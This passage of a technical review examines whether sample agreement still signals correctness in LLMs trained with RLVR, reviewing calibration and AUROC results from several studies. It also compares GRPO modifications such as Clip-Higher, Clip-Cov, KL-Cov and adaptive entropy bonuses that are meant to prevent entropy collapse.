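The same calculation shows that when all $n$ samples agree, the probability of drawing a different answer could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ at the 95% confidence level, which is 9% for 32 samples and 3% for 100.

A low AUROC may therefore mean only that the test used too few samples. In the earlier sharpening example, agreement could distinguish the right answer from the wrong one with 500 samples, but barely with ten. Before concluding that training has destroyed the signal, a developer should draw more samples from both checkpoints. To save compute, the developer can draw the extra samples only for questions whose answers are still unanimous, since the answers to the other questions already disagree.

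## What tests of agreement on trained models have found

Few researchers have run this comparison on the same model before and after RLVR. Most published tests examine only finished models or vary something else, such as whether the model reasons before it answers. Most also use open models with no more than 32 billion parameters. These tests clearly show that samples from trained models often agree on wrong answers, but they are much weaker evidence that RLVR causes this agreement.

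### Tests across stages of training

The closest match to the right design is a student course project on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The task was Countdown, which involves combining a few given numbers to reach a target. The project compared the model after supervised fine-tuning alone with two versions trained further, one on preferences between pairs of responses and the other by reinforcement learning with checked answers. The student drew 64 samples from each version on 200 held-out problems, and also varied the temperature of the version with only supervised fine-tuning to see what sharpening alone would do.

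| Version | Temperature | Average agreement | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.7 | 0.321 | 0.418 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.5 | 0.332 | 0.368 |
| Preference-trained | 0.7 | 0.381 | 0.359 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.7 | 0.334 | 0.359 |

The final ECE is 0.338 in the project's text but 0.359 in its table. Both are below 0.368, the fine-tuned version's lowest ECE across six temperatures, so reinforcement learning did not damage calibration here.

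However, most of the improvement over the fine-tuned version at the same temperature seems to be a side effect of lower accuracy. In every version, the accuracy of the most common answers was higher than their average agreement, so ECE is roughly the difference between the two. The figures in the table imply that this accuracy was about 74% for the fine-tuned version and 69% for the one trained by reinforcement learning. Of the 0.059 fall in ECE, about 0.046 came from lower accuracy and only 0.013 from higher agreement. An AUROC would show whether agreement had become any better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the project doesn't report one.

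Countdown also makes unanimous errors unlikely, because wrong solutions come to many different numbers while every right one comes to the target. Agreement on a problem rarely exceeded 0.8. The project is a counterexample to the claim that RLVR always makes agreement overconfident, but it provides little evidence about nearly unanimous samples, which are the main worry.

Other work reports that reinforcement learning harms calibration. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) treats this as established for training on right-or-wrong rewards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models were well calibrated on question answering when their confidence came from repeated samples, and that instruction tuning by reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration. Instruction tuning usually rewards other qualities besides checked answers, so the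 result may not carry over to RLVR. Even when calibration is poor, agreement may or may not still rank right answers above wrong ones.

The same paper found that chain-of-thought reasoning also broke calibration. Its theory is that a base model is calibrated when it can easily predict, before it starts writing, how its own answers will be distributed. This prediction is harder when the answer depends on reasoning the model hasn't written yet. Models usually reason for longer after RLVR, so if their calibration is worse, the cause could be the reward, the longer reasoning or both.

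*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often sampled responses are too similar to provide a signal of uncertainty. Liu drew ten responses to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and grouped similar responses together. On 40% of the questions, all ten fell into one group. Semantic entropy is zero on every such question, so its AUROC across those questions is 0.5 by construction.

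The 40% figure depends heavily on how Liu measured it. The main test cut responses off at 40 tokens and grouped them by shared letter pairs, which can group two sentences together even if they differ in a name or the word "not". In a check on 50 questions, the share of questions whose responses all fell into one group dropped from 32% at 40 tokens to 10% at 100 tokens and 8% at 200. Liu acknowledges that part of this drop occurs because longer texts overlap less. The grouping method matters just as much. On a subset of 200 questions, grouping by letter pairs gave 28.5%, while using models that judge whether one response implies another, as in the original work on semantic entropy, gave 6% to 9%. Grouping by text embeddings gave 79% on the full set.

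Identical responses also explain only part of the weak signal on TruthfulQA. On the 60% of questions where the responses formed several groups, semantic entropy still had an AUROC of only 0.572. A model that has learned a misconception may word it in several ways, or alternate between two versions of it, and still be wrong.

Liu compared successive versions of two open models on the same 200 questions to find out which stage of training makes responses more alike. Each cell below gives the share of questions whose ten responses all fell into one group, followed by the average number of groups per question.

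| Model family | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (Mistral-7B) | 0.0%, 9.28 | 1.5%, 8.63 | 4.0%, 8.01 |
| Tulu 3 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.0%, 9.46 | 0.0%, 9.02 | 0.5%, 9.31 |

Liu concludes that preference tuning, the last stage of Zephyr's training, is the main cause of the collapse, but the evidence is thin. The increase from 1.5% to 4.0% is a change from three questions to eight, and the average number of groups fell by about as much in fine-tuning (0.65) as in preference tuning (0.62). The percentage rose much more in Qwen3-14B, from 1.0% in the base model to 28.5% in the instruction-tuned one, but Qwen released no intermediate version that would show at which stage this happened.

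Tulu 3 is more relevant because its last stage combined preference tuning with RLVR. Its responses fell into a single group on only one question in 200, and they were slightly more varied than after fine-tuning. A training recipe that includes RLVR can therefore leave responses diverse. But Liu could not separate the effects of RLVR from those of preference tuning, and TruthfulQA asks open factual questions, unlike the checkable tasks that RLVR rewards. The comparison also didn't test whether agreement among Tulu 3's responses predicts that they are right.

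### Tests that switch reasoning on and off

Users can turn reasoning on or off in the Qwen3 models without changing the parameters, so researchers can study the effect of reasoning separately from that of training. Althoubi drew eight samples per question in each mode from the 8B and 32B versions, on five question sets. The table gives the chance that two wrong answers to the same question were identical.

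| Questions | 8B, reasoning on | 8B, off | 32B, reasoning on | 32B, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.509 | 0.379 | 0.487 | 0.297 |
| AIME | 0.263 | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.096 |
| AMC | 0.253 | 0.218 | 0.594 | 0.163 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.771 | 0.650 | 0.744 | 0.609 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.748 | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.590 |

Wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on than off in all ten comparisons, with a median difference of 0.133. When Althoubi kept only the questions on which both modes had at least two wrong samples, nine comparisons had enough questions left, and all nine went the same way, with a median difference of 0.124. Many of the individual differences could be chance, since the 95% interval excluded zero in only three of the nine. The stronger evidence is that the direction was the same across two model sizes and five sets of questions.

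The position of the options accounts for some of the agreement on multiple-choice tests, but it can't explain the increase. Both modes used the same parameters and prompts, so any fixed preference for a position was the same in both.

Both modes use the same parameters, so RLVR cannot explain the difference between them, and the experiment doesn't show how RLVR affected either one. The results do support the idea that when a model makes fewer random slips, the errors that remain are the unanimous ones. RLVR could have this effect by making a model reason for longer, even if the reward did nothing else to concentrate wrong answers.

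Reasoning also reduced the number of questions on which this concentration can do harm. If most samples are right, the vote is right however the errors are distributed, so Althoubi counted the questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right. Averaged over the ten comparisons, their share fell from 36.9% with reasoning off to 13.6% with it on. The reduction was much larger on AIME (79.8% to 17.0% for the 8B model) than on GPQA Diamond (47.0% to 33.9%). The benefit is therefore much smaller for hard science questions, and the remaining errors coincide more often there too.

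The two effects roughly cancel in the accuracy of voting. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points in four reasoning models and by 3.5 points in four non-reasoning ones. The two Qwen3 models were in both groups, with reasoning on in the first and off in the second. But the reasoning models had fewer errors to correct, and voting removed almost exactly a quarter of the errors in both groups. When only a minority of samples were right, voting still found the right answer 9.8% of the time in the reasoning models and 14.4% in the others. We would expect a lower rate in the reasoning models if concentrated errors make voting less effective, but the difference could be chance ($p = 0.10$).

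Agreement remained a useful signal in both modes, though its AUROC was lower with reasoning on:

| Model and questions | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH-500 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| 8B, other four sets pooled | 0.805 | 0.869 |
| 32B, MATH-500 | 0.939 | 0.956 |
| 32B, other four sets pooled | 0.830 | 0.893 |

Pooling probably exaggerates the difference. With reasoning off, both models failed on most AIME problems and gave many different wrong answers. Those errors are easy to rank below the right answers to MMLU-Pro questions, on which samples agree more often. Turning reasoning on removes most of these easily detected errors, which lowers the pooled AUROC even if agreement works just as well within each set. On GPQA Diamond alone, the AUROC was 0.742 with reasoning on and 0.735 with it off for the 8B model, and 0.773 and 0.772 for the 32B model. Agreement did better with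 reasoning off on only three of the five sets.

Del and colleagues made a similar comparison with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI whose reasoning effort a user can set to low or high. On mathematics, physics and psychology questions, agreement was a markedly weaker measure of uncertainty at high effort for the same total number of tokens. But high-effort responses are longer, so there were also fewer samples to compare. The result is a good reason to take more than a handful of samples when responses are long, but it doesn't establish that each sample was less informative.

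### Agreement as a filter on hard questions

Althoubi proposes that concentrated errors explain a failure of majority voting that Bahuguna (2026) reported in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* without finding a mechanism. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Majority voting lowered the chance of a right answer, compared with a single sample, on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

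These results are compatible because voting almost always selects the model's most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of samples and one wrong answer in 50%. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote among 64 is almost always wrong. If the right answer is instead the most common, at 40% of samples, voting raises accuracy to nearly 100%. Large gains on a few questions can therefore outweigh smaller losses on many.

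The shares of questions harmed by voting are less alarming than they seem, because they mostly reflect how hard the test was for these models. With this many samples, voting hurts on almost every question where the majority answer is wrong but at least one sample is right. The majority answer was wrong on 63% of the questions for Qwen and 69% for Llama.

Bahuguna then tested agreement as a filter. The procedure drew eight samples and accepted the majority answer if at least six agreed. Otherwise, it drew more samples and voted among 64. It used about a third fewer samples than voting among 64 every time, and its accuracy was about 0.1 points lower, at 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama. None of 22 settings did meaningfully better. The filter had little room to improve accuracy, however informative agreement was, because it never declined to answer and a larger vote will usually pick the same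 answer when six of eight samples agree.

Accuracy at each level of agreement is more informative for someone deciding which answers to trust:

| Agreement among samples | Qwen questions | Qwen accuracy | Llama questions | Llama accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

If we treat the three rows as three levels of confidence, the AUROC is about 0.58 for Qwen and 0.50 for Llama. High agreement helped somewhat in identifying Qwen's correct answers, although nearly half of its high-agreement answers were wrong, and it didn't help with Llama. Part of the reason is that these models often guess on four-option questions. At their majority-vote accuracies, lucky guesses limit the AUROC to about 0.71 for Qwen and 0.63 for Llama.

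Althoubi's explanation doesn't fit this case well. Neither model has a reasoning mode, yet agreement was a poor guide for both. On the same questions, Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of at least 0.735 with its reasoning mode on or off. The difference between the studies more likely reflects how much the models know about graduate-level science than whether they reason.

Bahuguna also tried to include reasoning models but couldn't get comparable answers from a commercial hosting service on a small budget. MiniMax-M2.7 finished only 65% of its responses within 16,384 tokens, and Qwen3.5-9B finished none within 4,096. Scoring only the finished responses would have favoured questions the models could answer quickly.

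### How agreement performs in finished reasoning models

Del and colleagues ran the broadest test of models that have already learned to reason. They drew ten samples per question from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B on 17 tasks. They tested agreement, the confidence from 1 to 100 that the model stated with its answer, and the plain average of the two. With several samples, they averaged the stated confidence of those that gave the majority answer. To estimate how each signal improves with more samples, they used random subsets of the ten. The table shows AUROC averaged over the three models.

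| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other technical subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Stated confidence from one response matched or beat agreement between two responses. By contrast, agreement did much better than stated confidence for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o on GSM8K, although those tests used different prompts and numbers of samples. Agreement is also at a disadvantage with two samples because it can take only two values, match or no match.

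With two samples in mathematics, stated confidence alone scored 0.734, and averaging it with agreement raised the score to 0.842. This is good evidence that agreement still carries information about correctness, because adding an unrelated signal would not have helped. The gain was nearly the same for any mixture that gave both signals some weight, so a developer doesn't need a large labelled set to tune the weights.

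One case looks much like collapse, though the averages don't show it. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K, agreement scored only 0.570 with two samples and 0.597 with eight. If nearly all of the right answers were unanimous, a score of 0.597 would mean that about four in five wrong answers were unanimous too. Stated confidence scored 0.777 on the same questions with eight samples, and combining it with agreement raised the score only to 0.780. GSM8K is easy for a model of this kind, so the few remaining errors are probably ones it makes consistently. On the much harder AIME, the same model's agreement scored 0.880 and its stated confidence only 0.706. The AIME figures come from just 60 problems, but they suggest that agreement can work well for a model on one test and badly on another, even within mathematics.

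The differences between the three models are only weak evidence about the effect of RLVR. Del and colleagues describe gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B as trained with RLVR, whereas DeepSeek-R1-8B learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. With eight samples in mathematics, agreement had an AUROC of 0.833 for DeepSeek-R1-8B, 0.812 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.739 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. This order is consistent with direct RLVR weakening the signal, but the models come from different developers and vary in size, and Del and colleagues sampled gpt-oss-20b at a temperature of 1.0 and the other two at 0.6. The gap between the two RLVR models is also larger than the gap between gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-8B.

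### Tests on commercial models

The most recent test of leading commercial models covers GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both of which now have successors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, used 200 questions from each of four financial datasets. For each of up to ten kinds of change, they made three variants and scored, from 0 to 1, how consistent the answers were across the original and the variants. Most of the variants changed the question itself, for example by rewording it, reordering the options, translating it or adding irrelevant text.

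| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

The paper emphasises that 60% of all errors had high consistency. Checking only inconsistent answers would therefore miss most errors. But about 90% of all cases had high consistency, so an uninformative signal would have put about 90% of the errors in that group too. Consistency separated the cases fairly well, since the error rate was almost six times as high when consistency was low. Treated as a high-or-low signal, it has an AUROC of about 0.66. Keeping only the consistent answers would have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

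Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1.0 reduced consistent errors only from 5.24% to 5.05% of all cases, so nearly all of them had a perfect score. A perfect score should mean that the variants gave identical answers, but Zhang and colleagues report identical wrong answers in only 77.7% of the consistent errors, so the exact share with identical answers is uncertain. Many of these errors still persisted when the question was reworded, and drawing more samples of the original question would probably not have revealed them.

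The pattern was strongest in FinQA, where the model has to calculate a number from financial tables. In FinQA, 83% of the errors were consistent, compared with 48% in the easier of two sets of exam questions for financial analysts. Numerical answers rarely match by chance, so the FinQA errors must have a systematic cause. The models may have misread the tables the same way each time. Mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern, because a model that gave the true answer every time would count as consistently wrong, so it is worth checking a sample of unanimous errors by hand before attributing them to the model.

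The two models also shared 159 consistent errors, about 3.5 times the 45 that Zhang and colleagues expected if the models failed independently. Some overlap is unavoidable because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Still, a second developer's model provides less independent confirmation than its separate training might suggest.

These results can't isolate the effect of RLVR, because outsiders have access only to the finished models. They show that an agreement threshold carries over poorly from one test to another. Althoubi cites Ding's audit of repeated samples, in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where its agreement exceeded 0.8. That figure is imprecise, because it comes from separate runs by students who did not record the model version. But it is about eight times the error rate that Zhang and colleagues found above the same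 threshold on financial questions, with newer models and a different measure of consistency. Zhang and colleagues recommend estimating the share of consistent errors on a small labelled sample from each new subject before relying on an agreement threshold to filter answers.

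## Changing the training so that entropy stays higher

A developer who controls the training can also try to prevent the collapse. Researchers have proposed many changes to the GRPO loss since early 2025, and most take only a few lines of code. They judged these changes mainly on accuracy and on exploration, which they usually measured by pass@k. A change can do well on both without making agreement among samples a better guide to correctness.

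Changing the clipping limits has no effect unless the run makes several updates per round of rollouts. At the first update of a round, the policy is still the one that generated the rollouts, so the ratio $\rho$ is 1 and neither limit applies. Xu and colleagues found that entropy can still collapse in runs with one update per round. Preventing that requires a method that doesn't depend on $\rho$.

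### Clipping

*DAPO* introduced a widely adopted change, Clip-Higher, which gives the two clipping limits separate values:

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big)$$

*DAPO* keeps the lower clipping limit at 0.2 but raises the upper one from 0.2 to 0.28, because the upper limit mostly slows the growth of unlikely tokens. In a successful rollout, an upper limit of 0.2 lets a token with a probability of 0.01 rise only to 0.012 before the objective stops rewarding the increase. For a token at 0.9, the maximum would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the limit doesn't restrict it. In DAPO's runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

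With the new limit, the rare token's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.0128 in one round. The small difference between the limits compounds over rounds. If the probability grew by the maximum every round, it would take 22 rounds to reach 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one.

Clip-Higher clearly raised entropy in DAPO's runs, but it accounts for little of the system's gain over plain GRPO on AIME 2024. Leaving unfinished responses out of the loss raised the score from 30% to 36%, and Clip-Higher then raised it to 38%. A gain of two percentage points on a 30-problem test is less than one problem, so we can't tell from this comparison whether Clip-Higher improves accuracy.

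Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of the two limits in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. The upper limit (clip-high) lowers entropy because it restricts how much probability unlikely tokens can gain in successful rollouts. The lower limit (clip-low) raises entropy because it stops unlikely tokens in failed rollouts from losing more probability. It too affects mostly unlikely tokens, since a token with probability 0.01 reaches it after losing 0.002, while one at 0.9 reaches it after losing 0.18. Despite the similar name, Clip-Higher raises entropy, because it loosens the upper limit.

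The proof requires that one token dominates at most positions, as it does in trained language models. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a single token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before RLVR and at 92% after 360 steps. In a randomly initialised model, where no token dominates, clipping left entropy roughly constant.

When rewards are random, the covariance formula predicts no change in entropy, so training on them isolates the effect of clipping. Entropy still fell in experiments by Park and colleagues and by Chen, Li and colleagues (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025), and both groups attribute the fall to clipping. Chen, Li and colleagues add that lower entropy does not by itself improve accuracy.

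Park and colleagues also checked the effect with real rewards and the AdamW optimiser. They copied a Qwen2.5-3B model after one update and gave each copy the same second update, with different clipping limits switched on. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. So when both limits are 0.2, clipping as a whole lowers entropy.

Removing the upper limit raised the average pass@32 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four mathematics tests from 53.5% to 58.5%, while single-attempt accuracy barely changed (38.0% to 38.2%). Removing the lower limit instead reduced pass@32 to 50.2% and single-attempt accuracy to 35.6%. These are averages over three runs per setting, and results varied much more between runs when either limit was removed. On MATH500, the standard deviation of single-attempt accuracy between runs was 2 points with both limits, 11 without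 the upper one and 12.5 without the lower one. At least one run must have gone badly in each setting with a limit removed, so adjusting a limit is safer than removing it.

Jin and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with four updates per round, were consistent with the direction of both effects. Final entropy was 0.018 nats with both limits at 0.2. It was 0.539 when they raised the upper limit to 0.28, 0.047 when they tightened the lower limit to 0.12, and 0.016 when they loosened the lower limit to 0.28. Removing both limits gave only 0.067, probably because the probabilities of unlikely tokens could then fall as freely as they could rise.

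The best upper clipping value depends on the model and the data. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, values of 0.25 and 0.265 slowed the collapse and improved test accuracy in a run with four updates per round. At 0.28, the value DAPO used, entropy rose sharply and accuracy did not improve. The Skywork run started from a model that already wrote long chains of reasoning, whereas DAPO started from a base model.

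Clip-Higher can also delay the collapse without preventing it. Verma tried it on a search agent, a model that looks things up before it answers. Entropy did not collapse at first, but it later fell as it had without Clip-Higher. A test of a few hundred steps would have been too short to show the drop.

### Dropping or penalising updates with high covariance

Cui and colleagues proposed two methods that act on only a few tokens. Both give each token in the batch a score, using the probability $p_i$ that the policy gave it and its advantage $A_i$:

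$$c_i = (\ln p_i - \overline{\ln p})\,(A_i - \bar{A})$$

The bars mark averages over the batch. The average score is the covariance that the first-order theory links to falling entropy, so tokens with high scores should contribute most to the fall.

Clip-Cov drops the updates for some of these tokens. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* gives the original settings, under which Clip-Cov randomly selects 0.02% of the batch's tokens, all with scores between 1 and 5. In a batch of 4,096 responses averaging 1,000 tokens each, that is about 800 tokens out of four million.

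KL-Cov instead takes the tokens with the highest scores and keeps their updates, but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the policy that wrote the rollouts:

$$\rho_i A_i - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

*HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), which proposes a method for training on very few questions, uses KL-Cov as a baseline, applying the penalty to the top 0.02% of tokens with $\beta = 1$. At the first update of a round, the current policy is identical to the one that generated the samples, so the penalty is at its minimum and has no gradient. KL-Cov, like clipping, therefore needs several updates per round to have any effect, whereas Clip-Cov works with one.

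At a token entropy of 0.2 nats, Clip-Cov only keeps unlikely tokens in failed responses from becoming even less likely, much as the lower clipping limit does. The average log-probability of sampled tokens is about minus the entropy, so the log-probability of a token with a probability of 1 is only 0.2 above the average. That token would need an advantage of 5 to reach the score of 1 required for selection. The largest possible advantage in a group of 16 is 3.87, so no likely token can qualify. A token with a probability of 0.05 in a failed response with an advantage of −0.58 scores 1.6. At higher entropy, Clip-Cov can also hold back likely tokens in successful responses. At 0.73 nats, for example, a near-certain token qualifies once its advantage passes about 1.4.

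Cui and colleagues compared both methods with plain GRPO and Clip-Higher on seven mathematics tests. The table gives the averages from verl's guide, followed by the scores on two of the tests.

| Method | Average, Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Average, Qwen2.5-32B (%) | AIME 2024, 32B (%) | MATH-500, 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 84.2 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
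| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 84.6 |

Both covariance methods did better than Clip-Higher on average, and their gains over GRPO were larger for the larger model. Clip-Higher raised AIME scores a great deal but lowered the MATH-500 score by seven points. When entropy had levelled off in the plain GRPO run, it was still more than ten times as high in the KL-Cov run.

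These results are a weak basis for choosing between Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. The published averages differ slightly from the plain means of the seven scores, and Clip-Cov has the higher plain mean for the 7B model, at 41.7% to KL-Cov's 41.1%. Jin and colleagues also found that neither method improved the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although both kept entropy near 0.2 nats.

Clip-Cov worked better than any other method Verma tried on the search agent. Entropy oscillated less and less, then drifted down from about 0.73 nats to 0.64 by step 750. The run also kept the upper clipping limit at 0.28, so this result can't be attributed to Clip-Cov alone. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on one question set and 5.6 on another. Gains of that size amount to only three questions and two on the 36-question tests Verma used at first, so the run is better evidence about entropy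 than about accuracy. In a later run with a different training schedule, response length collapsed despite Clip-Cov.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) reports a much worse failure. A Qwen2.5-7B run with Clip-Cov scored 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000, and it never recovered. Responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box, where the checker could read it, fell from 95.2% to 1.0%.

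Yu and colleagues suggest that the failure sustained itself, because a group in which every rollout fails gives the model no correction and leaves Clip-Cov no high-covariance tokens to act on. They trained with eight rollouts per question, so at a success rate of 0.2%, only 1.6% of groups would contain a right answer.

Small batches may have contributed. The run made one pass through 8,000 questions in more than 4,000 steps, which suggests fewer than two questions per step. With eight responses of 500 tokens to each question, a step would cover at most 8,000 tokens, and Clip-Cov would select 0.02% of them, which is fewer than two tokens. A developer with batches this small should check how many tokens Clip-Cov selects. Yu and colleagues ran each method once per model size and used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, so their results don't show how common this failure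 is. Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy of the six methods they tried on the 3B model.

### Adding entropy to the objective

The oldest remedy is to reward entropy directly. The objective becomes the usual one plus $\alpha H$, where $H$ is the average token entropy and $\alpha$ is a small coefficient. At each position, this bonus pushes a token's logit by

$$-\alpha\, p_v(\ln p_v + H)$$

For the earlier example with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the pushes are −0.31, +0.16 and +0.15, each multiplied by $\alpha$. The bonus moves probability from the likely token to the others, whether or not they lead to right answers. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, entropy can rise as high as 11.9 nats, at which point the text is random.

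A fixed coefficient is difficult to set because a value that works in one run can ruin another. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* tried five values on a partly trained 7B model. At 0.0001, entropy still fell towards zero. At 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, entropy eventually exploded and the model collapsed, sooner with larger coefficients. Yet in an earlier Skywork experiment, 0.005 prevented entropy collapse better than 0.001 and gave higher test accuracy.

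Verma had the same trouble with the search agent and found no stable value for the entropy bonus coefficient. One likely reason is that the pressure on entropy changes during training while the coefficient stays fixed, so a value that balances it at step 50 may be too low or too high at step 400.

The Skywork models use an adaptive coefficient instead. The developer sets a target entropy, and the coefficient changes at every step $k$:

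$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } H_k \le H_{\text{target}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + \Delta & \text{if } H_k < H_{\text{target}} \\ c_k - \Delta & \text{if } H_k > H_{\text{target}} \end{cases}$$

The target is 0.2 nats, $\Delta$ is 0.005 and $c$ starts at zero. After one step below the target, $c$ is 0.005, ten times the smallest fixed value that led to an explosion. This can work because the bonus switches off as soon as entropy rises above the target. An implementation should keep $c$ from going below zero. Otherwise $c$ becomes negative while entropy is still above the target, and when entropy first drops below the target, the bonus term pushes it down further.

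With this rule, entropy stayed at or above roughly 0.2 nats throughout the training of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising. In a run with four updates per round, the rule also prevented the collapse and improved test accuracy, but entropy became unstable. The technical report recommends adaptive control only for runs with one or two updates per round. It suggests that the bonus may raise the probability of many unwanted tokens because it acts on the entire vocabulary.

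The Skywork recipe also leaves out groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, because the entropy bonus would still apply to them. As these groups become more common, keeping them would give the bonus more weight relative to the reward, which can destabilise training.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, use entropy in a different way, which is easy to mistake for a bonus. They add a term to each token's advantage:

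$$A_t + \min\left(\alpha H_t,\ \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\right)$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy at the token's position, $\kappa$ is 2, and $\alpha$ is 0.4 for GRPO. The cap prevents the term from changing the sign of the advantage. At a position with an entropy of 1 nat, in a group with 4 right rollouts out of 16, the term raises a token's advantage from 1.73 to 2.13 in a right rollout and from −0.58 to −0.29 in a wrong one. Training treats $H_t$ as a fixed number, so the term does not directly push entropy up.

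The method therefore reinforces successful choices most strongly where the model was uncertain, which reduces that uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues intend this. They want longer reasoning with more checking, and they report higher pass@k even with 256 attempts per question. They added the term to a system that already used Clip-Higher. When Jin and colleagues added it to plain GRPO, entropy collapsed slightly further, to 0.017 nats. The method may help accuracy and exploration, but it is not a reliable way to get higher entropy.

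### Giving some tokens less weight

Jin and colleagues found that training on successful rollouts alone drives entropy almost to zero. To keep it higher, they multiply the loss of every token with a positive advantage by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. When $\lambda$ is 0, the model learns only from its failures, which keeps entropy high, and when $\lambda$ is 1, the method is ordinary GRPO.

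They tried three schedules. The first leaves out positive advantages for half the run, then raises their weight $\lambda$ steadily to 1. The second raises $\lambda$ a little with each pass through the data. In both, entropy rose early and then declined as $\lambda$ grew. The third starts $\lambda$ at 0 and adjusts it at every step, adding 0.05 when entropy is at or above a target of 0.2 nats and subtracting 0.05 when it is below. This run ended with entropy at 0.187 nats and had the highest average math accuracy of the variants they tested, at 45.7%, slightly above plain GRPO's 45.0%.

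Adjusting $\lambda$ has an advantage over an entropy bonus because it changes only how strongly the model learns from rewarded tokens, without raising the probability of tokens that never appeared in a rollout just to increase entropy. The drawback is that successes count for less whenever entropy is low. Jin and colleagues point out that the training of QwenLong-L1.5, a model for long documents, instead adjusts learning from failed responses, switching off their updates depending on the current entropy.

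Another proposal is to train only on tokens at high-entropy positions, where a response could continue in several ways. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work finding that a small minority of these tokens accounts for most of the gain from policy-gradient training. This is mainly a way to improve accuracy. A position where one token has a probability of 0.99 has very little entropy, so excluding it from training preserves little of it, and updates at uncertain positions can still reduce entropy there.

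A 2026 method, EP-GRPO, scales each token's advantage according to the entropy at its position instead of making an all-or-nothing choice. It adds a second signal, the difference between the policy's probability for a token and a reference model's, so that tokens in the same response can receive different credit. GTPO, from 2025, limits the rise in entropy that comes from penalising responses in which the model was confident, which is nearly the opposite of what the other methods aim to do.

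### Comparing the methods on the same model

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with most of these methods, using the same mathematics questions for each. The first eight rows below are runs with four updates per round. Accuracy and pass@64 are averages over five mathematics tests, and the last column is accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a coding test.

| Change to GRPO | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy (%) | Pass@64 (%) | Coding accuracy (%) |
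|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 12.4 |
| Clip-Higher, 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 5.9 |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 | 9.4 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 7.9 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 7.6 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1 | 72.1 | 7.2 |
| Entropy term in the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5 | 71.0 | 11.8 |
| Reweighting, target 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 | 6.9 |
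| One update per round | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 7.9 |

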